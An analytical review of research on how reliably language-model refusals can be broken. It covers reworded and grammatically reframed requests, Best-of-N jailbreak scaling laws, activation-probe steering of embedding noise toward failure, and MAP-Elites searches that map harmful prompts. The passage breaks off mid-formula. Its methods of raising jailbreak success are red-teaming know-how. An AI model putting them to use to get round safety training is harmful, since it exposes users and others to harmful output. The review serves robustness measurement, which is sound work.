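The average escape rate on GPT-4.1 was 5.3%, which suggests a stable model. The share of prompts with any escape was 31.8%, which suggests an unstable one. To relate the two, let qᵢ be the chance that a random rewording of prompt i escapes. The average rate is the mean of the qᵢ, and the any-flip rate after n rewordings is

F(n) = the mean of 1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ over all prompts.

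With one rewording, F(1) is the average rate. F(n) rises with n, and fastest when all prompts are equally fragile. The table compares two hypothetical models with the same average. In the first, every rewording of every prompt has a 5.3% chance of turning a refusal into compliance, while in the second the chance is 16.5% for 32% of the prompts and zero for the rest.

| Rewordings per prompt | Any-flip rate, all prompts equally fragile | Any-flip rate, 32% of prompts fragile |
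|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 24% | 19% |
| 25 | 74% | 32% |
| 100 | over 99% | 32% |

GPT-4.1's results fit the second model well. A tester who tried only five rewordings per prompt could hardly tell the two models apart, and one who reported only the any-flip rate could make the first model look as vulnerable as they liked by trying more rewordings. Reporting the any-flip rate for several numbers of rewordings would show how concentrated the fragility is.

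### Do all edits of the same size have the same effect?

An any-flip rate also needs a control, because it does not show whether another edit of the same size would have worked as well. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, included one when they tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, they replaced one word with a synonym, using the model's activations to choose the word that contributed most to refusal. In the control, they replaced a word that contributed almost nothing. They took ten answers to each version. Replacing the word that contributed most lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while the control changed it by at most 2.

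The effect of adding a particular word was also fairly predictable. For each model, the researchers scored tens of thousands of words by how far each one moved the activations towards refusal when appended to sample prompts. They then tested 40 words on new prompts. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect on refusal was between 0.54 and 0.96. On Qwen3.5-4B, the lowest-scoring group of words reduced refusals by 17 points, the highest-scoring group increased them by 37, and the six groups in between followed the expected order. Refusal therefore changed gradually with the score, even though every edit added only one word.

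On harmful prompts, swapping the most influential word lowered refusal rates by 8 to 23 points, but a separate model's harmfulness ratings of the answers rose by at most 0.04. Many of the lost refusals were therefore not jailbreaks. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, the researchers could find no synonym without a harmful association. Only models checked that the swaps preserved the meaning.

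Changing a request's grammar can have larger effects. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, such as questions and conditional sentences, and tested them on 16 open models. They counted a success if at least one of ten answers was harmful. The conditional form was the most effective on every model, raising the success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points. The size of the increase also depended on the measure. On Gemma 2 2B, the largest increase was 60 points with ten sampled answers but 24 with a single greedy answer.

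The models still represented whether a prompt was harmful. A simple classifier, trained on their activations for commands, separated harmful from harmless prompts with about 70% accuracy in every grammatical form. The researchers suspected that safety training had tied refusal to commands, because between 59% and 87% of the user prompts in three public training datasets ended in one. To test this, they trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B from its base model. When all the safety examples were commands, conditional requests succeeded 85% of the time and commands never did. When the safety examples had varied grammar, conditional requests succeeded 8% of the time and commands 23%. The weakness thus follows a pattern in the training data and covers a whole class of prompts rather than isolated wordings.

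A closely matched paraphrase can barely change one model's refusal rate but have a sizeable effect on another's. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) compared two versions of a sentence introducing the user as a lawyer, matched in length and style. Llama refused 11 of 200 requests with one version and 12 with the other, while Apertus, another open model, refused 34 and 57.

A small edit can also change which requests a model refuses while barely changing its overall refusal rate. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 received pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit. It refused 74.8% of the time when the purpose was to help others and 76.5% when it was self-serving. Yet the refusal rate differed within 32 of the 88 pairs, 15 in one direction and 17 in the other. The model answered each version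 only four times, so chance could account for some of these differences.

### The opening sentence of a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a small change in that text can also affect the outcome. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) took opening sentences that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had written and had the model complete the reasoning and answer 15 times from each one. They scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

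For a request about identity theft, answers scored an average of 0.98 when the opening presented the question as something the model itself was trying to work out. With a similar opening that noted that someone was asking the question, all 15 answers scored 0. On a second model trained on the same teacher's outputs, the averages for the two openings were 1.00 and 0.13.

The published examples cover six requests. Nine of the openings explicitly mention that a user or someone else is asking, and none of these had an average failure probability above 0.07. Openings in which the model treated the task as its own usually led to more compliance, but their averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.99. For some of them, the 15 answers were split between refusal and compliance. A few words can therefore change the outcome, but in these examples it depends largely on whether the opening presents the request as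 the model's own or someone else's.

Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests whose outcome varied widely between chains of thought but hardly at all once the chain was fixed, so their examples are likely to show sharper switches than typical requests would. Even on these requests, GPT-OSS-20B settled on an outcome more gradually during its reasoning than the DeepSeek model did. GPT-OSS-20B's safety training taught it to reason about safety rules, whereas the DeepSeek model learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning. But the models also differ in size, so the comparison does not establish that training caused the difference.

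## How much of the flipping is sampling noise, and how much comes from the wording?

Models sample their answers at random, so a prompt that got a refusal before an edit and a harmful answer after it might have got the harmful answer without the edit. Before attributing a flip to an edit, a tester needs to know how often the outcome flips when the prompt stays the same.

### Flips without an edit

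Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts the random draws). A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 answers.

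When each request is sampled 20 times, it can flip even if harmful answers are rare. If p(x) is 0.01, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. A flip rate of a quarter therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the requests are close to an even split. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of the 20 answers 92.5% of the time.

Mixing temperatures also adds to the flips. The next table shows the share of requests whose label changed across the five seeds at a fixed temperature.

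| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Answers can flip even at temperature 0, where greedy decoding involves no random draw. These flips partly come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on which other requests the machine is processing at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then develops differently. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers at temperature 0 to 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

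Other tests found the same behavior. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), repeated greedy runs reproduced only 12% to 58% of the answers exactly, and the verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. The verdict changes nearly cancelled out, so the averages stayed fairly stable. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature 0. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

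In reasoning models, chance can largely determine the outcome early in the response. Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of their selected requests and resampled the rest of the response from successive points in the chain of thought. For the DeepSeek model, the spread of outcomes fell sharply within the first few sentences, and in many cases after just one. Sampling noise then acts much like a change of wording, because the randomly sampled opening becomes part of the input for the rest of the response.

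### How much of it comes from the judge?

A judge that samples its verdicts can create a flip even when the model's answer hasn't changed. Larsen's main judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these sets of answers. So the judge alone caused at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 such sets.

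These counts miss cases where the judge gave different labels to answers that differed only trivially. Larsen used a second judge on two of the models, and the two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers. Keeping only those answers lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the difference as judge noise, because the filter also removes answers that really are borderline.

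Answers flip more often in ambiguous categories. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By this standard, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Reproducing part of a song or book isn't clearly harmful, and a short extract may count as partial or full compliance. Merging the labels therefore lowers the average flip rate across the four models, from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

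Randomness in the judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Monteuuis and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge called the answer harmful ten times in a row. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut one attack's success rate from 86% to 32%. Even mild inconsistency can produce a large drop, because a judge that flags an answer 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. At a judge temperature of 0, the success rate was the same whether they required one harmful verdict or ten.

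A consistent judge can still make errors that depend on wording, and repeating the judgement won't remove them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed the verdicts of three model judges 57% to 100% of the time. If an edit to a prompt makes the model add a disclaimer to the same harmful content, such a judge will record a change from compliance to refusal.

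### What a single flip can show

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request 20% of the time, and editing the request doesn't change that rate. A tester who samples one answer to each version will still see a refusal followed by a harmful answer 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2).

Trying many rewordings makes false discoveries more likely. If every wording has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, sampling one answer for each of 25 rewordings will produce at least one harmful answer about 40% of the time. The prompts that looked fragile in Heverin's rewording study may therefore fail about equally often under every wording.

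A single flip after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit mattered, but the evidence quickly becomes strong if the flip persists over repeated samples. If the probability p of a harmful answer is the same for both versions, the chance of ten refusals before the edit and ten harmful answers after it is (p(1 − p))^10. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, this chance is less than one in a million for any p.

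### Separating wording from sampling

A larger version of this test makes N augmentations of each request and draws M answers to each. Write p_a for the failure probability of augmentation a, and q for the average of p_a over all augmentations. If a harmful answer counts as 1 and a safe one as 0, the variance of a single answer is

q(1 − q) = Var(p_a) + the average of p_a(1 − p_a).

The term Var(p_a) measures how much the augmentations differ, and the other term is sampling noise.

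Two models can both have q = 0.2 for different reasons. If the first gives a harmful answer a fifth of the time on every augmentation, all of its variance is sampling noise. If the second always gives harmful answers on a fifth of the augmentations and never on the rest, all of its variance comes from the wording. With M = 1, both models give harmful answers to about 20% of the augmentations, and we can't tell them apart by increasing N. With M = 10, the second model gives either 0 or 10 harmful answers to each augmentation, while the first gives between 0 and 4 to most of them.

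Even then, the raw scores exaggerate the effect of wording. In the first model, the observed rates have a standard deviation of about 0.13 at M = 10, although the true rates are all equal. The variance from sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/M, so we can estimate it and subtract it from the observed variance.

*Brittlebench* (2026) uses the same kind of split for ordinary benchmarks and adds a term for differences in question difficulty. When there is only one random answer per wording, its estimate of the wording effect includes sampling noise, so it treats that estimate as an upper bound. Which effect is larger can depend on what is measured, even within one experiment. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of answers and resampling explained 11%. For the number of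 ideas, the prompt explained 4% and resampling 34%.

### Scaling laws for repeated attempts

The best-known experiment with random augmentations, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), used a very large N and M = 1. It tried up to 10,000 augmentations with random typos and capitals for each of 159 harmful requests, and counted a request as broken if any answer was harmful. By that measure, the attack success rate was 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% on GPT-4o.

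The success rate (ASR) grew with N roughly as a power law,

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b),

where a and b are fitted constants. Extrapolating from 1,000 augmentations to 10,000 gave an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

In smaller experiments from the same study, trying 500 random augmentations of each prompt got three models to comply with 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as sampling 500 answers to the unaltered prompt. The attack also worked at temperature 0, though its success rate fell by 0.7 to 27.7 points, depending on the model. Random edits therefore have an effect that resampling alone doesn't reproduce.

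When Hughes and colleagues resampled the successful prompts 100 times at temperature 1, the prompts worked again only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. At temperature 0, most either worked nearly every time or failed nearly every time. The edits had made a harmful answer the most probable response to some prompts, while other prompts had succeeded by chance during sampling.

Judge errors also accumulate over so many attempts, a problem that *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand will almost certainly flag at least one if it grades 10,000 of them. Hughes and colleagues reduced this risk by reviewing the flagged answers by hand.

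Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain where a power law could come from. A request with success probability θ per attempt survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially. But a set of requests contains easy and hard ones. The easy ones break early, and the survivors are increasingly the hard ones, so the average falls more slowly. If θ follows a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1) with parameters u and v, then for large N

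ASR ≈ 1 − C · N^(−u), with C = Γ(u + v)/Γ(v),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The exponent u depends on how many requests have a θ close to zero.

The distribution, fitted to 100 attempts per request, predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Inserting each request's observed rate into 1 − (1 − θ)^N gave an error of 12.04 points. That method fails because a request with a true success rate of θ = 0.005 per attempt has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. Its observed rate is then zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed, although the chance of no successes in 1,000 attempts is less than 1%.

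Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied repeated answers to the same prompt. Without an adversarial suffix, the share of unbroken requests again fell roughly as a power of the number of samples. With one, it could fall much faster on weaker models, following

1 − ASR ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

for k samples. The exponential factor appears when even the safest prompts keep some minimum chance of failure.

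We can't tell from these curves whether wording or sampling causes the failures. Feng and colleagues treat each attempt as a new draw of the attack, the answer and the verdict, while Halder and colleagues keep the prompt fixed, yet both find power laws. A power law requires only that some requests are much harder to break than others.

### Biroli's two barriers

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) varied N and M together. Its largest experiments tested two Qwen chat models on 400 harmful requests, with 100 augmentations of each request and 300 answers to each augmentation. Smaller experiments covered three other models. Most augmentations added random noise to the request's token embeddings.

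Biroli's model, which borrows from the physics of particles crossing energy barriers, gives the failure probability of one augmentation as

p = exp(−α − η/T),

capped at 1, where T is the temperature. The barrier α belongs to the request and is the same for all its augmentations. The barrier η varies randomly from one augmentation to the next, following an exponential distribution with rate β, so the chance that η exceeds some height h is exp(−βh). A large β means that most of the extra barriers are low.

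Each request has its own α and β. Across requests, α and the logarithm of β each follow a bell curve, and the two may be correlated. Five numbers therefore describe a model under a given kind of noise: two averages, two spreads and a correlation.

Since η is never negative, no augmentation of a request can have a failure probability above exp(−α), its ceiling. An augmentation is within a factor of ten of the ceiling if exp(−η/T) is at least 1/10, so η can be at most T · ln 10. At T = 1, the share of augmentations that meet this condition is

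1 − exp(−β · ln 10) = 1 − 10^(−β).

The table applies this formula to the median α and β of each model. Its last column shows the share of a single answer's variance that comes from differences between augmentations. That share is c / ((1 + β)(2 + β)(1 − q)), where c is the ceiling and q = cβ/(1 + β) is the average failure probability.

| Model | Ceiling | β | Augmentations within a factor of ten of the ceiling | Variance due to augmentation |
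|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.9% | 2.48 | 99.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 0.41 | 61% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 0.14 | 27% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 0.12 | 25% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before chat training | 57% | 7.6 | nearly 100% | 1% |

For a typical request, Gemma's failure probability is fairly even across augmentations, while Qwen2.5-7B's varies widely and is less than a tenth of the ceiling for three-quarters of them. The two Qwen2.5-7B rows used the same amount of noise. Training the base model to be a chat assistant lowered the ceiling and made the failure probability vary much more across augmentations.

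The last column looks different because sampling noise dominates in every row. Harmful answers are rare even at the ceiling of most of these models, so a single answer is weak evidence about its augmentation. Retesting a successful augmentation is more informative. In Biroli's model, an augmentation that has worked once on a typical Qwen2.5-7B request works again 6.2% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a new augmentation. For Gemma, the two figures are nearly equal, at 5.3% and 4.9%.

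The comparison between model families is less reliable than it appears in the table, because a model can look even under one kind of noise and rugged under another. Biroli set the noise separately for each model, aiming for a typical failure rate of 1% to 5%. On Qwen2.5-3B, the share of augmentations within a factor of ten of the ceiling ranged from 22% to 61% as the amount of embedding noise changed, and was 33% when random typos and capitals were used instead.

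The choice of judge affects the measured failure rates as much as sampling noise does. From a hand check of 500 answers from Qwen2.5-3B, Biroli estimated that 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Relabeling the same answers with the stricter judge lowered the average rate of flagged answers from 4.4% to 0.3%, and the share within a factor of ten of the ceiling from 61% to 36%. The failure rates in the table are rates of flagged answers, and most of the flagged answers from Qwen2.5-3B were harmless.

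The formula must also fail at low temperatures. As T approaches 0, it predicts that p approaches zero for every augmentation with a positive η, but Hughes and colleagues jailbroke the model on many requests at temperature 0. Biroli tested temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. Within that range, the formula predicted the effect of a new temperature 3.7 to 7.5 times more accurately than a version that divided both barriers by T.

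### From 100 augmentations to 10,000

Biroli fitted the five numbers to the runs with 100 augmentations, then predicted the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000 augmentations. On both Qwen chat models, the predictions were off by an average factor of about 1.2 (0.09 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). Predictions from the Beta distribution of Feng and colleagues were off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9.

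This is good evidence for the form of the model, but the fit used more answers than the runs it predicted. It used 30,000 answers per request (300 for each of 100 augmentations), while the runs used 10,000. Predicting new requests was also harder in one case. When Biroli fitted the model to Qwen2.5-3B on half of the requests and tested it on the other half, the average error was a factor of 2.9 with the main judge, but only about 1.1 with the stricter one.

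In Biroli's model, the success rate never follows an exact power law. The exponent rises slowly with N, because very hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies. On Qwen2.5-7B, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 augmentations to 0.89 at 3,000.

Biroli also disputes the exponential fall that Halder and colleagues describe. Any finite set of requests has a hardest member. Once the others have broken, the curve depends only on that request and falls exponentially, even if the curve for a larger set would keep falling more slowly. In Biroli's data, the switch to an exponential fall came later when the set was larger, as this explanation predicts. But Biroli tested random noise, whereas Halder and colleagues saw the exponential fall with optimized suffixes, which could still give every prompt a minimum chance of failure.

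### Predicting an augmentation's effect from activations

η is partly predictable from the model's state before it answers, so it is not just unpredictable noise. Biroli trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict how an augmentation's failure probability, on a logarithmic scale, differs from the average for the same request. At layer 30 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, the probe explained 69% of the variance on requests outside its training data.

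At the embedding layer, R² was zero. In another run on the same model, it rose from 0.24 at layer 4 to 0.41 at layer 20 and 0.67 at layer 31. This suggests that failure is erratic across the input but varies more smoothly with the model's late activations, since a single weighted sum of those activations captures most of the differences between augmentations.

The zero at the embedding layer is weak support for this idea. Biroli added noise only to the user's tokens and left the chat template unchanged. If the last token belongs to the template, its embedding is the same for every augmentation, so a probe at that layer cannot tell them apart. The gradual rise through the later layers is more informative. The best layer gave an R² of 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.19 for Gemma, where the augmentations differed little and random variation in the counts hid much of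 the difference.

In another experiment, Biroli tested whether the input surface is really erratic. He took 120 augmentations of Qwen2.5-3B prompts and changed the noise vector by less than 2% of its length, in the direction that most increased the probe's prediction.

| Change to the noise | Rate of flagged answers |
|---|---|
| One step towards safety | 2.2% |
| None | 5.6% |
| One step towards failure | 16.4% |
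| Two steps towards failure | 23.8% |
| Four steps towards failure | 38.1% |
| Four steps in a random direction | 5.8% |

The failure rate rose steadily with each step in the chosen direction and barely changed in a random one. So near these inputs, the failure probability is steep in at least one direction and nearly flat in most others. It looks erratic only to someone who samples noise at random, because each sample lands at an unknown point along the steep direction.

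The table leaves out a few cases where the last token's activation became abnormally large. If they were included, the rate in the "towards safety" row would not fall. With the stricter judge, one step towards safety lowered the rate from 0.73% to 0.14%, and four steps towards failure raised it to 1.8%, so the effect isn't entirely due to the main judge's false alarms.

All of Biroli's models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and the probe was trained on noise added to embeddings, which no user could type. No one has tested whether the same late-layer score would rank typos or rewordings by how dangerous they are.

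## Do failures form wide regions when a model's prompts are mapped?

Biroli took small steps around individual prompts. To see how failures are arranged across a whole model, researchers have to test prompts that differ in many ways and place them on one chart. Several groups have done this with *quality-diversity search*, a family of methods that look for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. Here, a good solution is a prompt that draws out a harmful answer.

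### How the search fills a grid

The method behind these charts is an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which works as follows:

1. Choose a few traits of prompts, such as length or style of attack, and divide each trait into bins. The combinations of bins form a grid of cells.
2. Place some starting prompts in the cells that match their traits.
3. Pick a prompt from the grid at random and alter it.
4. Send the altered prompt to the model under test, score how harmful the answer is, and find the cell that matches the prompt's traits.
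5. If that cell is empty, or the new prompt scored higher than the one already there, keep the new prompt. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 3, and repeat thousands of times.

Each cell ends up holding the most harmful prompt that the search found for it, its *elite*.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to jailbreaks, using a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. One model rewrote an existing prompt to fit a chosen cell, and a judge decided whether the new prompt or the cell's elite had drawn the more harmful answer. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 elites worked on the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested, and 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

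The search did worse when it could only rewrite prompts within their own cells, so a successful prompt in one category was a useful starting point for another. This suggests that failures in different categories have something in common. But Samvelyan and colleagues wanted a varied collection of attacks, which a full grid provides even if the model would refuse most prompts in each cell.

### The Manifold of Failure maps

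Munshi and colleagues used MAP-Elites to study how failures are distributed across prompts. GPT-5-Mini rated each prompt's indirectness and claimed authority from 0 to 1, and these two ratings set the prompt's position on a 25-by-25 grid. Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each answer in ten categories of harm, and the highest category rating became the prompt's harm score. For each target model, the search began with 100 prompts and ran for 15,000 rounds. Half of the alterations changed either a prompt's indirectness or its claimed authority, and the rest included paraphrases, added suffixes and blends of two prompts.

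| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, of 625 | 394 (63%) | 227 (36%) | 452 (72%) |
| Filled cells scoring above 0.5 | 370 (93.9%) | 146 (64.3%) | 0 |
| Average score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Nearly every cell on Llama-3-8B's map is harmful. On GPT-OSS-20B's map, the harmful cells cluster among direct requests with low or moderate authority and along the edge of maximum authority, with safe cells mixed in. Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form "attraction basins", extended regions in which diverse prompts lead to similar harmful behaviour. They also report that these regions persisted with three defences in front of Llama-3-8B.

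### One harmful prompt is enough to mark a cell

The value shown for a cell c is a maximum:

M(c) = the highest harm score among all tested prompts in c.

A harmful cell therefore shows that at least one prompt with those traits got a harmful answer, but a wide failure region requires most prompts in it to have a high failure probability.

To see how much these two claims differ, suppose that failures were scattered at random, so that every tested prompt had the same chance q of getting a harmful answer. A cell that received n prompts would look harmful with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. On Llama-3-8B, 15,000 prompts spread evenly over 394 cells would put 38 in each cell. A q of only 7% would then make 94% of the cells look harmful, which is the share on the real map. On GPT-OSS-20B, with 66 prompts per filled cell, a q of about 1.5% would match the map.

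These are not estimates of the true failure rates, because Llama-3-8B's map would look nearly the same whether the model failed on 7% or 90% of the prompts in a typical cell. The search also creates new prompts from the most harmful ones it has found, so even the true rate among its prompts would not apply to ordinary prompts.

Chance makes the problem worse. The search scores a prompt from an answer sampled at temperature 0.7, so a prompt with a low failure probability can win a cell through one chance failure. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) re-evaluated the solutions that MAP-Elites had kept in a robot walking task and found that they performed worse than their original scores. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) adds that a lucky solution may stay in its cell permanently, because no later solution can beat its inflated score. The same could easily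 happen with jailbreaks, since Hughes and colleagues' successful prompts worked again less than half the time.

The judge's false alarms accumulate across the prompts in a cell, as they do over repeated attempts. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a cell with 38 safe prompts has a 54% chance of looking harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much the judge can matter in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They drew 100 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unaltered requests and counted a request as broken if the answer selected as best, or any answer, passed the check. The success rate was 100% using a search for refusal phrases, 50% using a model judge, and about 42% using an informal manual review.

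### Neighbouring cells may hold unrelated prompts

The two traits leave out most of what distinguishes one prompt from another, including the subject of the request. The elite in one cell might be about fraud and the elite in the next about violence. Prompts in adjacent harmful cells may therefore differ greatly in wording, meaning and the model's activations, even though they are similar in indirectness and authority.

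The traits are also uncertain because a model assigns them. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that noise in a trait score can put a solution in the wrong cell.

The solid appearance of Llama-3-8B's map is also weaker evidence of a continuous region than it seems. If 93.9% of cells were harmful and randomly placed, two neighbouring filled cells would still match 89% of the time (0.939² + 0.061²). For GPT-OSS-20B, the figure would be 54%. To be evidence of regions, neighbours would have to match more often than this, and ideally their prompts would concern the same request.

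Sentence embeddings preserve more of a prompt's meaning than two traits do. *ProbeLLM* (2026) used embeddings to plot the failures of 12 models in two dimensions. On some models the failures formed a few separate clusters, and on others they were scattered over many small ones. However, these failures were of many kinds, not only jailbreaks. The plot also leaves out the prompts that the models handled correctly, so a cluster might only mark a topic that the search sampled often.

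### The picture depends on the search method

Munshi and colleagues also ran other searches with the same budget and placed their prompts on the same grid. PAIR and TAP use an attacking model that revises a prompt based on the target's answers. The table shows how many of the filled cells were harmful.

| Search method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 370 of 394 (94%) | 146 of 227 (64%) |
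| PAIR | 291 of 384 (76%) | 73 of 395 (18%) |
| TAP | 255 of 261 (98%) | 68 of 160 (43%) |
| Random sampling | 30 of 33 (91%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

On GPT-OSS-20B, the share of filled cells that are harmful falls from 64% to 18% when PAIR replaces MAP-Elites on the same grid. The share therefore depends on the search method as well as the model. MAP-Elites found twice as many harmful cells as PAIR, but PAIR filled far more of the grid.

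That second difference affects how to interpret the blank cells, which make up 37% of the map for Llama-3-8B and 64% for GPT-OSS-20B. Munshi and colleagues suggest that large parts of GPT-OSS-20B's grid resist their method of altering prompts. PAIR filled 395 cells on the same model, so many of the blank cells must be reachable.

The search may have left some cells blank because the model behaved safely there. A prompt's traits do not depend on the model that answers it, so random sampling should fill about as many cells on one model as on another, but it filled 33 on Llama-3-8B and 5 on GPT-OSS-20B. The settings include a "quality threshold" of 0.05 for empty cells, so a prompt with a lower harm score probably cannot fill one. If so, a cell in which every answer was clearly safe would stay blank and be left out of the calculation. Counting all blank cells as safe would lower the harmful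 share to 59% for Llama-3-8B and 23% for GPT-OSS-20B.

### Do different models fail in the same cells?

Munshi and colleagues mapped five more models with only 3,000 queries each, and repeated each run three times.

| Model | Cells filled | Harmful cells (average ± standard deviation) | Harmful share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 27.9% | 146 ± 77 | 84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.3% | 128 ± 84 | 84% |
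| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 95 ± 2 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2% | 85 ± 1 | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.6% | 71 ± 37 | 61% |

The number of harmful cells was stable across runs for two of the Claude models but varied greatly for Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. A single run at this budget therefore gives little information about the extent of those two models' failures.

The researchers measured the overlap between two models' maps by dividing the number of cells both models had by the number at least one had. The overlap ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 and was highest for Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Two random sets of 150 cells would overlap by about 0.14. However, the comparison uses the cells in each model's archive, and every search used the same kinds of alteration and the same trait scorer. Some overlap would therefore arise even if the models shared no weaknesses.

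A count of harmful cells is more informative. At least one model failed in 193 cells, and all five failed in 28 of them. If the models failed independently and only those 193 cells had received prompts, all five would fail in about 8 cells on average. The excess is evidence of shared weaknesses, though all five would also tend to fail in cells that received many prompts in every run. The published counts are also incomplete, because the 193 cells and the 296 in which no model failed account for only 489 of the 625 cells.

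### The bands along the authority axis

On all three main maps, scores change abruptly at certain levels of claimed authority. Llama-3-8B has narrow channels of lower scores at authority levels near 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, while GPT-OSS-20B has bands of high scores from about 0.25 to 0.35 and from 0.65 to 0.85. Munshi and colleagues infer that models recognise authority at discrete thresholds. If they are right, the probability of failure changes steeply along this axis, even on a map where nearly every point is scored as harmful.

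The channels may have a more mundane cause in the trait scorer. Language models asked for a rating between 0 and 1 may favour round numbers. Each row of the grid is 0.04 wide, so a scorer that used only multiples of 0.05 would never place a prompt in the rows starting at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76. The last three of these rows are close to Llama-3-8B's channels. A row with few prompts is less likely to contain a harmful one, so its maximum would be lower even if the model responded the same way to all levels of authority.

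The shared failures fit this explanation. The paper lists 12 cells where all five additional models failed, and none of these cells is in the four rows or the matching columns. If cells were numbered from zero, all 12 would correspond to pairs of ratings that are multiples of 0.05.

Round numbers cannot fully explain the pattern, though. GPT-5-Mini's map has more filled cells than a scorer that used only round numbers could reach. Such a scorer should also produce vertical bands along the other trait, but the paper reports none. GPT-OSS-20B also scored high around 0.80, where Llama-3-8B scored low. Counting the prompts in each row would help to separate the two explanations. A more direct test would be to write the same request at many levels of authority and estimate the failure probability at each.

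### A ceiling at exactly 0.50 and an impossible count

Four search methods, including random sampling, peaked at exactly 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini. Munshi and colleagues attribute this ceiling to strong safety training. But the scoring scale probably contributed, since methods of such different strength are unlikely to reach the same round number otherwise. The suffix search of Zou and colleagues also peaked at 0.50 on GPT-OSS-20B, where every other method reached at least 0.97.

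The paper's settings give equal weight to the judges' votes and their average probabilities. The natural reading is

harm score = 0.5 · (share of judges voting "unsafe") + 0.5 · (average probability).

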